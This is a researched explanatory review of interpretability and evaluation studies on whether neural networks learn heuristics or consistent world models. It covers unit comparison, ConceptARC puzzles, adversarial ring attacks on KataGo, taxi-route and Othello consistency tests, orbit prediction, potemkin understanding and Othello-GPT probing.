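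To compare explanations, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple stand-in models to the language model's preferences. They defined a preference as the average log-probability of the tokens in the first answer minus that of the tokens in the second. Each stand-in predicted this number from a weighted sum of chosen cues. They fitted the weights on 20,000 comparisons and tested the stand-ins on 5,000 others. The table shows the share of variance in preferences that each stand-in explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. A score of 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

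| Cues used by the stand-in | All pairs | Close pairs (margin between −0.2 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| All heuristic cues together | 0.886 | 0.687 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact difference between the numerals and between the units, on log scales | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities converted to a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

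The true margin's low score on close pairs, 0.022, is partly to be expected, because the margin barely varies among those pairs and so can't explain much of the variation in anything. The 0.763 in the second row is better evidence against exact conversion. If the model converted exactly and then made random errors, its preferences on close pairs should have little to do with which numeral or unit was larger, except when the pairs share a unit and "larger numeral wins" is the correct rule. The cues also seem to concern the sizes of the numbers rather than their appearance, since stand-ins that replaced the numeral comparison with first digits or the number of digits scored at most 0.186 on close pairs.

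A weighted sum might also understate how well the true margin predicts the model's preference, because that preference could level off once one quantity is obviously larger, and a straight-line formula would fit that badly. The researchers therefore tried two more flexible kinds of stand-in. Across all pairs, the true margin did slightly better than the two separate differences with an S-shaped curve (0.827 against 0.816), but worse with small neural networks (0.865 against 0.957). On close pairs, the separate differences did much better with both the curve (0.731 against 0.091) and the networks (0.736 against 0.356). The case for heuristics therefore depends mainly on the close pairs.

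Stand-ins only predict a model's output, so Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find out what the model computes internally. This method, described earlier, looks for an intermediate value in a model's activations and swaps it between inputs. Suppose the model is comparing 3 cm with 9 cm, so the correct answer is the second quantity. The researchers could replace its numeral difference with the one from "500 mm or 2 mm" (+2.4) and its unit difference with the one from "7 cm or 7 m" (−2). The sum is +0.4, so the model should now choose the first quantity.

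The model gave the predicted answer in 89.1% of such swaps, averaged over three layers; chance was 50%. The figure was 80.8% when the researchers instead searched for the two quantities on a common scale, and 77.7% when they searched for the two numerals and two units as four separate values. Swaps with randomly chosen subspaces did no better than chance.

These results suggest that the model relies more on comparing numeral with numeral and unit with unit than on converting each quantity first. Sasaki and colleagues predicted each answer by adding the exact differences, so a model that applied the correct rule by making these comparisons first would also pass. The results therefore do not show that the comparisons are coarse. The 80.8% result also suggests that the activations contain some information about the converted quantities. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not identify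 a unique procedure or rule out exact computation. They also found that a related model trained to reason in writing often wrote out the conversion. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and answered correctly.

### Right answers and right rules

For these tests, a researcher must guess the heuristic in advance, which is hard when a task has many possible shortcuts. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, instead asked models to state the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles based on 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with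 an arbitrary digit for each colour.

The team gave 480 test grids to three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sorted the rules the models stated into three groups: rules that used the intended concept, rules that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and rules that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

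An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This rule worked for the examples and every test grid supplied with the puzzle, so an accuracy score could not have revealed the problem. It would fail on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape filled a larger share of its rectangle than the others did.

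With text grids, o3 got 75.6% of the answers right, slightly more than the 73% people scored in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain, because the team could not classify 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. People also saw pictures rather than digits, and might have used digit-based shortcuts if they had seen digits.

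With pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply and the pattern reversed. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, and Gemini got 5.8% right but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance on a test from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Beger and colleagues argue that accuracy overstated the models' competence with text and understated it with pictures.

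That argument holds only if a stated rule reflects how the model reached its answer. The team found that the stated rule matched the model's own grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was right. This is reasonable support but not proof, because different rules can produce the same grid. The competence being tested is also specifically the ability to reason with humanlike concepts. The researchers don't call an unintended rule incorrect if it fits the examples, and some unintended rules might be just as general as the intended one.

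The team also tested directly for digit-based shortcuts, using a later model, GPT-5.2, and the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on which ConceptARC is modelled. They replaced the ten digits that represent colours with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves each puzzle unchanged but removes any numerical order among the colours. Accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits to 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. The drop is consistent with the model using the digits as numbers, although the unfamiliar format could also have caused some of it. The model still solved most of the puzzles, so digit shortcuts cannot account for most of its success.

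Testing each rule many times can also expose partial rules. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The two figures would be the same if, on each puzzle, the model either applied the right rule without error or had no useful rule. Errors in applying the right rule could explain part of the gap. A model with the right rule and a 10% chance of error on each grid would solve all ten only 35% of the time.

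Mondorf and colleagues found clearer evidence of partial rules in a much smaller network they trained from scratch. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. The extra examples rule out some of the partial rules that fit the first three, much as the added sentences ruled out word overlap in HANS.

### Attacks on Go programs

Researchers can also find failures first and then look for the shortcut behind them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible future moves, which runs outside the network. The attacking program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to the network's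 output for any position but not to its parameters.

The attacker learned to steer games towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a large ring. KataGo then fails to protect the ring, and the attacker captures all of it. This strategy won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The attacker lost to human amateurs, so it was not a strong player in general. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with the same strategy, without a computer's help.

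Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training the defender against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved defender. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness, but ring attacks beat the new design too. The table gives win rates for the original program and the first two defences.

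| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move by the program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after practice on ring positions | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | New trick in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after further practice | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
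| Defender after nine rounds | Ring around a small group of stones | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same defender | Elongated ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Attackers generally win less often when the program searches more, so rows with different amounts of search are not directly comparable. The defences made attacks harder, and the defender from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But it often lost to attackers that made rings with slightly different shapes, which human players find about as easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the programs learned about one variant did not generalise smoothly to the others. One would expect this if training had added a separate heuristic for each kind of ring.

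Positions that KataGo loses are weak evidence by themselves, because no computer can play Go perfectly and every program must therefore have weaknesses, whatever procedure it uses. KataGo's repeated failure to see something that people can easily teach to novices is more significant. Its strength in ordinary games also shows how well a procedure with such gaps can play.

### People take shortcuts too

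Before testing any models, Asami and Sugawara tested 304 English speakers. Each participant read a sentence such as "The boy kicked the ball" and, after it disappeared, answered a yes-or-no question about it. Some questions swapped the roles, as in "Did the ball kick the boy?" Someone relying on word overlap would answer "yes" to these, but the correct answer is "no". Participants were right 96.7% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 76.5% of the time when it was "no".

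The gap widened when people had more to remember. If the sentence stood alone, they got 86.9% of the "no" questions right. If it came joined to two others, they got 67.3% right, while their accuracy on "yes" questions stayed above 94%. The researchers' explanation is that people under pressure remember the words but do not fully work out the grammar. This is a milder form of the pattern that BERT showed on HANS. (People who took part of HANS itself did not show it. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with similar scores for both answers, and three linguists averaged 97%.)

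Few would conclude from this experiment that the participants didn't understand who kicked whom. They had the competence, but the demands of the task kept some of them from using it. Beger and colleagues cite several works that urge researchers to apply the same distinction to AI, including Chaz Firestone's 2020 article on comparing people and machines. A model might likewise fail because it lacks the rule, because its training never connected its knowledge to the task, or because of a separate difficulty. For example, when o3 saw puzzles as pictures, the team traced about half of its errors at least partly to misreading the image.

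Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failure by changing one demand at a time, as Asami and Sugawara did with memory. A pass can also have more than one explanation, because it rules out only the heuristics that would have failed on those inputs. After retraining, BERT passed HANS and no longer relied on word overlap, but it had learned a new shortcut for passives, which the researchers found only by testing it on sentences they had held back.

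## Tests of whether a network's predictions fit one consistent model of its domain

Tests designed to detect particular shortcuts can miss ones that nobody has thought of. When researchers know all the rules of a domain, as they do for a street map or a board game, they can instead check whether a network's predictions are consistent with one another. If the network uses one correct model of the domain, it must make the same predictions for two descriptions of the same situation, and at least one of its predictions must differ between two different situations.

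### Two routes to one corner

Suppose one taxi driver goes one block north and then one block east, while another starts from the same corner but goes east first, then north. They end up in the same place, so the same onward routes are open to both. A network trained to predict the next turn receives only the list of past turns. If it works from a map, it should accept the same onward routes after both lists.

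Drivers at two different corners may both be able to go north, so testing only the next turn doesn't distinguish the corners. But if one driver can then turn east while the other would be entering a one-way street the wrong way, the continuation "north, east" distinguishes them.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this idea. It covers domains with a finite number of states in which each step from a given state leads to exactly one next state. In the description of such a domain that uses the fewest states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. So for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other.

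Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the theorem to define two measures. They count a network as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold (1% in their main tests).

- **Compression** uses two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one history and check whether it also accepts them after the other. A pair of histories passes only if the network accepts all 30, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.
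- **Distinction** uses two histories that lead to different states. The researchers collect the shortest continuations that are legal after one history but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the network also accepts after the one history and rejects after the other. Precision starts from the continuations that separate the two histories according to the network, and is the share of them that really do.

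Each measure detects a failure that the other would miss. A network that accepted every continuation after every history would pass all the compression tests but have a distinction recall of zero.

An almost perfect score on a next-step test does not show that a network has the whole domain right, although a network that is right about the next step after every possible history must. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because few positions include a full column.

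### Taxi rides in Manhattan

To apply the measures to a real map, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of New York taxi rides and generated routes between them as lists of compass directions. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks through the streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and then the turns. (A third network, trained on shortest routes with varying street lengths to imitate traffic, scored much like the first.)

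The networks did well by ordinary standards but less well by the new measures. For pairs of start and destination absent from the training data, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Probes could also usually read the current intersection from the networks' activations.

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
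|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

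To test detours, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. A driver with a map would plan a new route after each change. The network trained on shortest routes usually failed after a few detours, although its routes without them had been nearly perfect.

Compression is a strict measure, and a low score does not show how far wrong a network is. If the 30 sampled continuations had 50 turns each, and a network wrongly rejected one turn in a thousand at random, only about 22% of pairs would pass. The network trained on random walks passed half the time, yet it handled detours almost perfectly until they became very frequent. It also passed every compression test that looked just one turn ahead, so its inconsistencies appeared only over longer routes. The other network may also have scored low because it had trained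 only on shortest routes, while the test histories were random walks.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 pairs of start and destination, and an algorithm followed the network's route for each pair through the real streets. Whenever the route took an illegal turn, the algorithm added a false street leading to the nearby corner that made the most later turns legal. About 20% of the routes from the network trained on random walks contained an illegal turn. The resulting map had streets labelled "north-west" that pointed east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others.

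Any source of errors would produce some false streets, so the researchers made a comparison map from correct routes, mislabelling a random turn in the same share of them as the network got wrong. This map looked much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network was not simply making occasional mistakes in writing out directions from a correct map.

### What the training games covered

The contrast between shortest routes and random walks also appears in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks that predict the next move from earlier moves, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games made up of legal moves. Both did well on the usual next-move and probe tests.

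| Measure | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games, 10% chance that a random legal move replaces the network's choice | 5% | 97% |

Synthetic games show far more of what the rules allow than championship games do. Strong players avoid bad moves, so championship records contain little evidence that those moves are legal. If a network correctly predicts that a champion would almost never make a certain legal move, it may give that move a probability below 1%, and the distinction measure then counts the move as rejected. Some of the first network's errors may therefore come from having learned how champions play rather than what the rules permit. That doesn't easily explain its illegal moves after a detour. It doesn't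 easily explain its compression score either, since a good move for a given board is good however the players reached it.

Large language models also gave inconsistent answers to small logic puzzles. The puzzles described where three people were sitting, with statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined where everyone sat. But when two sets of statements allowed the same arrangements, it often judged another statement possible after one set and impossible after the other. Its compression score was 0.21. All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, so the score doesn't show how current models would perform.

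### What a network infers from a few examples

Compression and distinction test a network on the task it was trained for. A person who knows a city can also use that knowledge for new purposes. If they learn that there is a café at a certain corner, they expect to find it there whichever way they approach, and they don't expect one at every other corner. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a test they call an inductive bias probe, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow several. Unlike an ordinary probe, the test does not read a network's activations.

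The test has four steps:

1. Give every true state of the domain a random label, 0 or 1, like deciding at random which corners have a café.
2. Train the network a little further on 100 histories with their labels.
3. Record the labels that it predicts for histories outside that set.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A network that generalises by the true states should give the same label to two histories that lead to the same state, whatever the labels were in that round. Across many rounds, it should not keep giving matching labels to histories that lead to different states. Two formulas measure these properties:

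R-IB = E[ 1{*m*(*X*; *D*) = *m*(*X*′; *D*)} | *φ*(*X*) = *φ*(*X*′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{*m*(*X*; *D*) = *m*(*X*′; *D*)} | *φ*(*X*) ≠ *φ*(*X*′) ]

Here *X* and *X*′ are two histories, *φ*(*X*) is the true state that *X* leads to, and *m*(*X*; *D*) is the label the network predicts for *X* after training on the small dataset *D*. The term in curly brackets is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs of histories and datasets. R-IB measures whether the network makes the same prediction for histories that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for histories that lead to different states. Even a perfect learner would give two different states the same random label about half the time, so the researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

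They tried the test on Othello and on a much simpler domain, a line with five positions. A history on the line is a list of left steps, right steps and pauses, so "right, right, left" and "right, pause" lead to the same position. They compared transformers with several designs that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running summary forward, including LSTM and Mamba-2. After ordinary training, all of the networks' top predictions on the line were legal, as were more than 99% of those in Othello.

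| Network | Line: respects states | Line: distinguishes states | Othello: respects states | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer trained on the domain | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM trained on the domain | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 trained on the domain | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

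In Othello, a transformer trained on millions of games respected board positions no better than one with random parameters, and distinguished them less well. Vafa and colleagues found that this is probably because different boards can have the same set of legal next moves, and telling such boards apart matters less for predicting moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. All five network designs showed a gap in this direction, both on the line and in Othello.

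When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had errors but still allowed the same next moves as the true board. This result does not by itself point to a bag of heuristics, because a network could also produce it by applying one uniform rule to a coarser set of states, with boards grouped by their legal moves. That grouping would still be an inadequate world model for planning ahead, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later.

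Other results in the same study show that training on Othello taught the networks something useful about the board. When the researchers trained the transformer to say whether black or white had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy if it had already learned to predict moves and 75.4% if it started from random parameters. Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on such tasks. The low probe scores therefore show only that the board did not determine how the networks generalised from 100 arbitrary labels, not that the networks had learned nothing about it.

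### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues took their main example from the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which made accurate predictions possible. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun, proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that don't involve tracing an orbit. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would generalise as Newton's law does.

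They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network the bin numbers as tokens. On new solar systems, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position.

The researchers then applied the inductive bias probe, with numerical labels calculated from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often predicted similar labels for very different physical states and different labels for similar ones. Next, they trained it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

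Finally, they trained it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems. They then took five samples of its predictions and used a program to search for a formula that fit each one. The program returned five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's law. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses and distances.

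A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the network could not have worked out the planet's mass from its path. The researchers allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. Within each system, the network then had to account only for distance.

They conclude that the network had "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model". The changing formulas are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because the five galaxies were random samples from a single test set and the search always returns some formula, even for numbers that follow no simple law. The results show that the network's force predictions did not follow Newton's law or, apparently, any other simple, stable law. This does not establish that the network contained five laws and switched between them, or that it predicted orbits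 using heuristics.

The team also gave a smaller version of the task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but described the force only as an "outcome". The models had to fill in the missing values. Most of their predictions were poor, even though the text they trained on must have included Newton's law many times.

### Changing the setup to get Kepler or Newton

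In reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the missing forces to three features of the setup. The first was the use of 7,000 bins. When a network receives bin numbers as tokens, each token starts out as an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from the data, including that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes on the original network to see how well it had learned this order. The best direction they could find in its token representations predicted the true coordinate with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. When they plotted the points of a circular orbit using these directions, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a rough map would struggle to calculate distances, and Newton's law depends on distance. (The network might have stored a better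 map in a form that a linear probe can't read, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.)

To find out what makes a good map emerge, they trained small transformers on waves in one dimension and found that the error in the map followed a simple formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins (*V*) requires about 2.2 times as many training tokens (*D*) to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes each position less precise.

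Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving the network the coordinates as continuous numbers. The original team had tried this and found that it worked less well, and Liu and colleagues found out why. When a network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates beat those that used bins at every training set size.

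These changes produced a network that fitted ellipses, in effect describing orbits as Kepler did. When the network received up to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the length and width of the ellipse and the direction of its long axis with an R² of about 0.998. They recovered the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9.

The last change was to limit the network to the two most recent positions. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give approximately

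next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

The two positions show the planet's speed and direction, and the force determines how that motion changes. With this limit, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, while R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The network with the longer context still made more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

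### Whether the fault lies in the network or the training

The reply shows that transformers can learn to represent forces from planetary positions alone. It does not show that the altered networks would have passed the original test, because Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, which do not test how a network would generalise to a new task. Their problem was also easier, because they simulated one planet at a time and gave every sun the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The original study varied the masses.

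Limiting the network to two steps also gives it part of the answer. Two positions are enough because of Newton's laws, and a network that receives only those positions can hardly predict the next one well without calculating something close to the acceleration. Liu and colleagues present the limit as a general assumption that nature works locally, which is far weaker than building in the law of gravity. Still, someone studying an unknown domain would not know in advance how much history to remove.

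The inductive bias probe compares a network with one world model chosen by the researcher, so a network that generalises by a different but equally consistent model will also fail. The ellipse-fitting network illustrates this limitation. Fitting an ellipse and moving the planet along it is a compact rule that is correct for every orbit of a single planet around a fixed sun. A network that used this rule would not be relying on a bag of heuristics, even though it would lack Newton's explanation. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based model would carry over to situations unlike those in training.

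Studies of planning problems also suggest that the setup matters. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions in five domains where each action is possible only under certain conditions and changes some facts about the world. The training data came from random walks and included both possible and impossible sequences. The researchers could extract explicit rules from the trained networks, and a standard planning program could use these rules with new starting points and goals. Networks whose attention favours the most recent relevant action generalised well to long sequences, but those with standard attention did not. Even so, rules extracted from a network trained on shorter sequences worked on long ones.

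Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained a language model on plans for problems such as stacking blocks. As in the studies of taxi routes and Othello, training on random walks generally led to a more accurate model of the domain than training on the best plans. They also found that some models' activations separated valid actions from invalid ones when their output probabilities did not. A test based only on output, such as compression or distinction, can therefore miss knowledge that a network contains but does not use in its predictions.

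Together, these results are evidence that transformers can learn a consistent model of a domain from sequences, but some networks still failed the tests. For example, the taxi network trained on shortest routes could not handle detours, even though a different training set might have produced a network that could.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

Few subjects have a complete list of states and legal moves, so researchers need another way to test whether a language model's answers about, say, poetry fit together. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) began with how exams work for people. People tend to misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables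 will both define haiku incorrectly and write them incorrectly.

Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that no person could answer correctly without interpreting the concept correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but gets something else about the concept wrong. If models can do this, passing an exam designed for people may not show that a model understands the concept.

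The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether each model could apply the concepts it had defined correctly. The tasks were to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, though it answered correctly when asked whether the word rhymed.

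The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. The models got about 27% of the classification questions wrong. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 mean no better than chance.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this doubling inflates the numbers. The post halves all three rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only for tasks where chance accuracy is 50%. Its stronger objection is to the idea of a keystone. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition does not prove that a person understands. The study did not give people the same tasks, so it did not directly test its central contrast between people and models. The post's author still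 doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they counted a model as having passed the keystone only if it defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on the later tasks. The researchers also argue that the tasks were not too hard, and give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make.

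Some of the tasks, however, added extra conditions. A model might have to illustrate two psychological biases while avoiding a third, or write a literary example that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". A model could fail such a task because of these conditions rather than the concept. When the task was to classify biases, the right answers were matters of judgement. They came from majority votes among experts who read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, a choice that the LessWrong post also criticises.

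The definition of potemkin understanding is also all-or-nothing, since a model qualifies if it gives a single wrong answer after a correct keystone. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises similar reasoning in another study, which took failures on enlarged logic puzzles as evidence that models do not think. It argues that human cognitive capacities come in degrees. If a capacity comes in degrees, a difference between people and models does not show that the models lack it altogether. The error rates are more informative than the label. Alison Hills's account of understanding requires both explaining and handling new cases, so a model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it a quarter of the time meets the first requirement fully and the second in part.

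Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on keystones. They asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. A model that applied a single consistent interpretation without error, even a wrong one, would not contradict itself. If it had a mistaken idea of a haiku, for instance, it would write the wrong kind of poem and then accept it as a haiku. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. Models trained to reason at length before answering contradicted themselves much less often, with rates of about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and between 1% and 2% for o3-mini.

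## Board-game networks: stored boards, local rules and look-ahead

Consistency tests compare a network's predictions with the true states of its domain, but they do not involve looking for those states inside the network. Researchers can look for them in networks trained on board games, because they know the exact board position after every move. The most closely studied example is Othello-GPT, the small transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested in versions trained on championship and synthetic games.

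In Othello, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Those discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and the same disc can flip many times in a game. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out which player holds each one requires tracking the flips.

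### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's only input was the list of moves so far, and its only task was to predict the next one. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token, initially represented by random numbers, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5 or that there was a board. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

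The network could not have memorised the games it was tested on. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C4, one of Othello's four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Its training games might have included some of the same board positions, reached through different moves, but to recognise a position from a different list of moves, the copy would already need something like a record of the board.

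The researchers looked for that record by training probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares, little better than the roughly 27% error of linear probes on a network with random parameters. Probes with an extra layer brought the error down to 1.7%. A probe that powerful might compute the board itself from traces of the move list, but the same kind of probe misclassified about 25% of squares on the random network, so training must have supplied most of the information.

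Li and colleagues then edited the stored board by gradually adjusting the network's activations until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. If the network used this record, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, its predictions averaged 2.23 errors before the edit and 0.22 after, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. In a second set of 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 1.76 to 0.18. No training game contains such a board, so the network can't have been matching it to a familiar sequence of moves.

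The version trained on championship games stored the board less accurately. Even the more powerful probes misclassified at least 9.4% of its squares, which fits its low scores on the consistency tests. Its training set also had less than 1% as many games as the synthetic set, so the style of play may not be the only cause.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white. If one direction in the activations stands for "the disc on D3 is mine", a high value means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. A linear probe for "black" has to give that direction one fixed weight, which will be wrong on half the turns. When Nanda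 and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

The right labels also made editing simpler. To flip a disc, the researchers added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's running total at each layer. The predictions then contained an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors. The earlier probes had failed because researchers looked for the right information under the wrong description, so a negative result from a probe may not mean that the information is missing.

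An edit at a single layer has some effect, but these results required edits at several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the running total to scratch paper on which some layers are still writing the board while others are already reading it. A single correction to the scratch paper does not change what other layers have already copied from it.

Later studies have found similar records in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer Othello network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiments to seven kinds of language model, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

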